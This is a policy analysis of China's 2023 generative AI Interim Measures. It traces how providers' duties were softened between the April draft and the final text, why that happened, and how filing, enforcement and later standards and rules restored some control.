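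The clause on "inclusive and prudent" regulation could matter more in practice, because it may influence how strictly officials enforce the other articles. But it does not protect a company if policy changes. 川島 recalls that the same phrase described official policy towards China's internet platforms before 2020, when they faced almost no antitrust enforcement. In 2021 the authorities took severe action against Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan. The exemption in Article 2 is more useful to a laboratory than this clause, because the laboratory can rely on it without waiting for anyone to act.

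### Computing power and data after the Measures

Governments acted on several of these subjects, but some of that work began before the Measures. Duan and colleagues report that Beijing's city government released a plan in May 2023, two months before the final text, that promised better coordination of computing resources and more open public data. Shenzhen announced an AI fund of 100 billion yuan, while Shanghai offered support of up to 20 million yuan and Chengdu up to 10 million. 川島 presents these local schemes as a response to central policy, in which he includes older programmes as well as Articles 5 and 6.

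At national level, MIIT and five other bodies, not including MOST, issued a plan for computing infrastructure in October 2023. It set a target of more than 300 exaflops of capacity by 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). In October 2024, the general offices of the party's Central Committee and the State Council published a policy to speed up the development and use of public data. Both subjects were on the national agenda before the Measures. For example, the NDRC and three other bodies had approved a network of computing hubs by February 2022. The overlap with Article 6 is therefore poor evidence that the article caused the later work.

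The state has also sought an international role through technical standards. In June 2024 MIIT, the NDRC, the national standards body and the party office that works alongside the CAC issued a guide to AI standards, again without MOST. According to 川島, the guide sets targets of more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026 and participation in drafting more than 20 international ones.

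The encouragement now also has a basis in statute. In October 2025, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress amended the Cybersecurity Law, one of the Measures' parent statutes, with effect from 1 January 2026. Under the new Article 20, the state supports basic AI theory and research on key technologies such as algorithms, and promotes training data resources and computing power. The article also calls for better ethical norms, closer risk monitoring and stronger safety supervision. It gives ministries a firmer legal basis for future rules on these subjects but, like Article 6 of the Measures, names no responsible body and commits no money.

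## How providers' duties changed from the April draft, and why

The CAC relaxed many of the duties on providers between April and July 2023. These duties are binding, unlike the encouragement clauses. *China's censors back down on generative AI*, a commentary from the German think tank MERICS, ranks the Measures among the most heavily amended rules in the CAC's history. The table below compares the main duties, based on the Chinese texts that Cai and Han Kun set side by side.

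| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Provider must be able to guarantee truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Article 7) | Provider must take effective measures to improve quality and increase these four properties (Article 7) |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate (Article 4) | Effective measures, suited to the type of service, to raise accuracy and reliability (Article 4) |
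| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch (Article 6) | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people (Article 17) |
| Bad output | Prevent a repeat within three months, by retraining or other means (Article 15) | Stop and remove illegal content, correct the problem by retraining or other means, and report it; no deadline (Article 14) |
| Users' identity | Require real identity information (Article 9) | No provision |
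| Profiling of users | Banned (Article 11) | No provision, but a new ban on collecting unnecessary personal information (Article 11) |
| Over-reliance | Prevent it in all users (Article 10) | Prevent it in minors (Article 10) |
| Misuse by users | Suspend or end service for breaches of law, business ethics or social morality (Article 19) | Act against illegal activity only, with warnings and limits as milder options; keep records and report (Article 14) |
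| Service agreement | No provision | Required with registered users (Article 9) |
| Services from abroad | No specific provision | CAC to have other bodies block or otherwise deal with violations (Article 20) |
| Fines set by the rule itself | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases or refusal to correct (Article 20) | None (Article 21) |

### From guarantees to effort

The draft's standard for training data was close to unworkable because developers take much of their text from the open internet and some from other models, and nobody can check that all of it is true. Industry representatives and lawyers raised this problem during the consultation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

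Zhang (2024) argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the final wording moves providers from strict liability towards a negligence standard. A company that took sensible steps to clean its data could comply even if some falsehoods remained. This reading is probably right, though because of the word "effective", inspectors could still treat a bad result as evidence that the measures did not work.

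The rules on output changed in the same way. The draft banned "false information" outright, while the final Article 4 bans "false and harmful information" as one kind of content that laws and administrative regulations already prohibit. A chatbot that invented a harmless book title would have broken the draft's ban, but under the final text its provider only has to keep working to make such errors rarer.

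The CAC loosened the limits on political content less than the accuracy requirements. Article 4 of the July measures dropped the draft's broad ban on content that might disrupt the economic or social order, but it added bans on content that endangers national security and interests or damages the country's image.

The three-month deadline mattered because retraining a large model is extremely expensive, as Zhang points out, and a provider might have faced the deadline again with each new kind of bad answer. Article 14 still lists retraining among the remedies but sets no deadline. In Huanqiu's *财经三人谈* (2023), a discussion of the new rules, Li Aijun compares Article 14 to a "safe harbour", a rule that protects a company from liability if it acts promptly. That seems too generous, because Article 14 grants no immunity and Article 9 still makes providers answer for output as producers of online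 content.

### Removed duties that survive in other laws

Providers probably still had to collect users' real identities after the final Measures dropped the draft's real-name clause. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, concluded on the day of publication that people could apparently use these services anonymously. But the draft clause only told providers to collect identities "in accordance with" the Cybersecurity Law, and omitting it from a departmental rule cannot repeal that statute. 川島 reads Article 24 of the law (2023 numbering) as covering generative AI providers, but notes a published opinion that the effect of the deletion is unclear.

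The profiling ban has no full replacement. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) explains that the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms let users switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags a company has attached to them. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), an overview from Han Kun, includes algorithms that generate content among those the 2022 rules cover. The law on personal information also applies, so a provider may profile a user if it has a legal ground, which the draft would have forbidden.

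The authorities can still impose fines where one of the parent laws provides for them. For breaches that those laws do not punish, they lost both the fine and the power to terminate a service permanently. They kept the milder penalties, the heaviest of which is suspending the service. The CAC seems to have made this change by choice, since the Measures' rank as a departmental rule did not rule out fines. The 2026 rules on human-like AI have the same rank and include fines in the same range as the draft's.

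### What the July text added

Some additions give providers new duties. Providers must sign agreements with registered users that set out each side's rights and duties. They must handle requests from individuals to see, copy or supplement their personal information, whereas the draft covered only requests to correct, delete or block it. They must also publish how they process complaints and how soon they reply.

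Of the additions, the duty to report increases state control the most. Under the draft, a provider that found bad output had to filter it and prevent a repeat. Article 14 of the final Measures also requires it to tell the relevant authorities about illegal content and about users who use the service for illegal activity. Rude or unethical use no longer counts as misuse, as it did in April, but the authorities now learn of cases that a company could previously have handled alone.

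Draft Article 4 already listed eight grounds of discrimination. The final list also has eight, adding health and dropping race but keeping ethnicity. Jia and Wang count the ban on discrimination as another new burden because they compare it with a different draft clause, which mentioned only race, nationality and sex.

Article 20 gave the authorities an explicit basis for acting against foreign services, which they were already doing. According to Zhang, they had told Tencent and Ant Group by February 2023 to keep ChatGPT off their platforms. 川島 observes that the article presupposes that some foreign services may lawfully reach Chinese users, but thinks the informal ban has continued.

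### Can inspectors demand the training data?

Article 19 requires a provider to "explain" its training data, labelling rules and algorithm to inspectors, and to give them "necessary" technical and data support. It does not clearly allow inspectors to demand the training data itself.

A company can explain the source and size of its data without handing over a copy. The duty to support an inspection is less clear. If inspectors suspected that a model was trained on stolen medical records, they could argue that they needed to see samples, and "data support" would plausibly cover that. Routine demands for the whole dataset would be hard to reconcile with the word "necessary".

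Article 17 of the April draft also required providers to disclose the quality of their data and the scale and type of hand-labelled data. It described everything on its disclosure list as information that could affect users' trust and choices. The July text shortened that list and added an open-ended duty to support inspections.

### Public comments and lobbying

Public comment is the best-supported explanation for the redraft. Duan, Cai and Jin write that the final text absorbed public feedback widely, and according to The China Project, consultation with industry likely produced the softer wording. Singer and Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describe "unprecedented pushback". Scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, and technology companies, above all Baidu, quietly lobbied for similar changes. Baidu had released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users a month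 before the draft appeared, so it had an obvious interest in the rules.

The closest we have to a record of who proposed a particular clause is a report on the security assessment. In June 2023, before the final text came out, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that seven Chinese scholars had proposed limiting the assessment to services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. Article 17 sets this limit. The scholars may have influenced it, but the test comes from the title of the CAC's own 2018 rules on security assessments, which the draft cited, so an official or another commenter could easily have proposed the same limit.

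Sheehan found that companies persuaded regulators to replace the ominous term "deepfakes" with "deep synthesis" in the CAC's 2022 rules. This makes it more plausible that they also had some influence on the 2023 measures.

### The leadership and the economy

The Politburo called for innovation while the draft was open for comment. This gave the CAC a political reason to soften the rules, but the call was too general to determine whether a retraining deadline should stay. Sheehan's work on the two earlier rules supports this view, since it found that Xi and other top leaders set priorities while mid-level officials, academics and companies shaped the provisions.

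Economic weakness gave Beijing another reason to soften the draft. Singer and Sheehan put growth at 3.1% in 2022 and youth unemployment at 21.3% in June 2023, and add that the American chip controls of October 2022 seemed to threaten the whole industry. But most of these pressures existed before the CAC published its strict draft in April, so they better explain why Beijing was open to a softer text than why the CAC changed course within three months.

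Some of the best-known signs of the new mood came too late to affect the Measures, which were issued by an order dated 10 July 2023. Premier Li Qiang met leading internet companies on 12 July, as Jia and Wang recount, and the NDRC endorsed a number of their technology projects.

### Bargaining between ministries

Zhang makes the fullest case that other ministries forced the CAC to compromise. She writes that the final text "appears" to result from intense negotiations, and describes MOST, MIIT and the NDRC as "countervailing forces" against strict regulation. Her evidence is that all three promote AI, that they signed the final text after the CAC had written the April draft alone, and that the final text cites the science law.

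The second point is weaker than it looks, because a solo draft followed by a joint rule was normal procedure. Sheehan's account shows that the CAC also published the drafts of the recommendation and deep synthesis rules under its own name, and that other bodies signed only the final versions. The choice of co-signatories and the speed were unusual in 2023. The two earlier rules took about four and ten months from draft to signature, while the Measures took three. That short interval does not suggest a long dispute, though the bargaining may still have been hard, particularly if the leadership wanted a quick result.

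Singer and Sheehan instead emphasise the NDRC. They see its place as second signatory as a sign of its rise, because signature order partly reflects influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. MOST came fourth, behind the education ministry, which by that measure would suggest weaker influence. But the ministries after the lead body may simply be listed in a customary order. Zhang cites a January 2024 opinion on future industries, led by MIIT, in which the education ministry also comes directly before MOST. A customary order would be weak evidence of who won the argument in 2023.

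MOST's influence on providers' duties is therefore only an inference from the ministry's mission, its signature and the citation of the science law. None of these connects MOST to any change in the table, including the end of the retraining deadline and the narrower security assessment. The commentators who make the inference are also not fully independent of each other, since Zhang thanks Jingxian Zeng, co-author of the Future of Privacy Forum's analyses, for research assistance. The inference may still be correct, because ministries that wanted faster growth could have backed the changes that scholars and companies were requesting. But that would make it even harder to tell whose pressure led to them.

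### Filing and registration

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing. In practice the authorities run a dedicated procedure for generative AI, with a lighter version for companies that use someone else's model. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its latest notice on the results, sets out the main steps:

1. A provider whose service can influence opinion or mobilise people applies through its local cyberspace office.
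2. A full filing ends with the CAC at national level. An application that directly calls a model already on file needs only registration, which the local office handles.
3. Once the service is running, the provider must display the model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product page.

The first services cleared this procedure within weeks. Asian Legal Business reports that eight companies and institutions, including Baidu, ByteDance and SenseTime, opened their models to the public in late August 2023. By March 2024 the number of filed services had reached 117, according to *How Chinese are Chinese Language Models?* (2024).

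By 31 October 2026 the CAC had counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications. Providers completed about 36 filings a month on average between March 2024 and October 2026, but in September and October 2026 they completed 133, or more than 66 a month. Local offices registered 224 applications in those two months, almost a quarter of all registrations to date. The new filings included three services that run on phones and one for human-like interaction.

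### Enforcement

In the best-known early action against unapproved services, Apple removed more than a hundred generative AI apps from its Chinese store in early August 2023, before the Measures took effect on 15 August. Zhang writes that Apple acted under orders. The removals were therefore not penalties under Article 21, but they showed that the authorities could shut out a service through the app store without fining anyone.

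Courts can also order companies to pay civil damages, which the removal of fines from the Measures did not affect. 川島 cites an April 2024 press report on a Chinese court that ordered compensation over AI-made images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, because they infringed copyright.

### Whether filing restored control

For public chatbots, filing seems to have restored much of the control that the redraft had relaxed. Jia and Wang noticed that Article 17, unlike the draft, does not state that the assessment must come before launch. But Zhang treats the assessment as a condition of launch and calls the system a licensing requirement. The first providers waited for clearance before opening to everyone.

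The final wording of Article 17 may even have made a stricter assessment possible. The draft named the 2018 rules on security assessments, but the final text refers only to "relevant state provisions", which left the authorities free to design something new. Zhang cites two lawyers who found the resulting assessment notably more stringent than the traditional one for online services, requiring providers to supply more detailed information and wait longer.

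Technical standards specified the duties that the redraft had left general. TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, issued the main one, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), which contains the 5% limit on harmful material in a data source. Singer and Sheehan call these standards "still highly burdensome", although the standards also gave developers a clearer route to compliance. Xie, Ren and Zhou now advise providers to keep a ledger recording the source and legal status of their training data. A company could hardly prove its data lawful without one, although Article 7 does not mention a ledger.

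*Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, from the ChinAI newsletter on Chinese AI, describes how the standard became softer between the April draft and the final Measures. Firms that use AI only internally stay outside the system, and those that build on a filed model face a lighter procedure. The CAC's totals don't show how strict the review is, because they leave out refusals, abandoned applications and waiting times.

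Separate rules later restored other controls. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in its files, and app stores must check for them. The 2026 rules on human-like AI forbid services designed to make users of any age dependent. For emotional companions, this restores a duty that the July text had kept only for minors. The 2026 rules also require a new security assessment once a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
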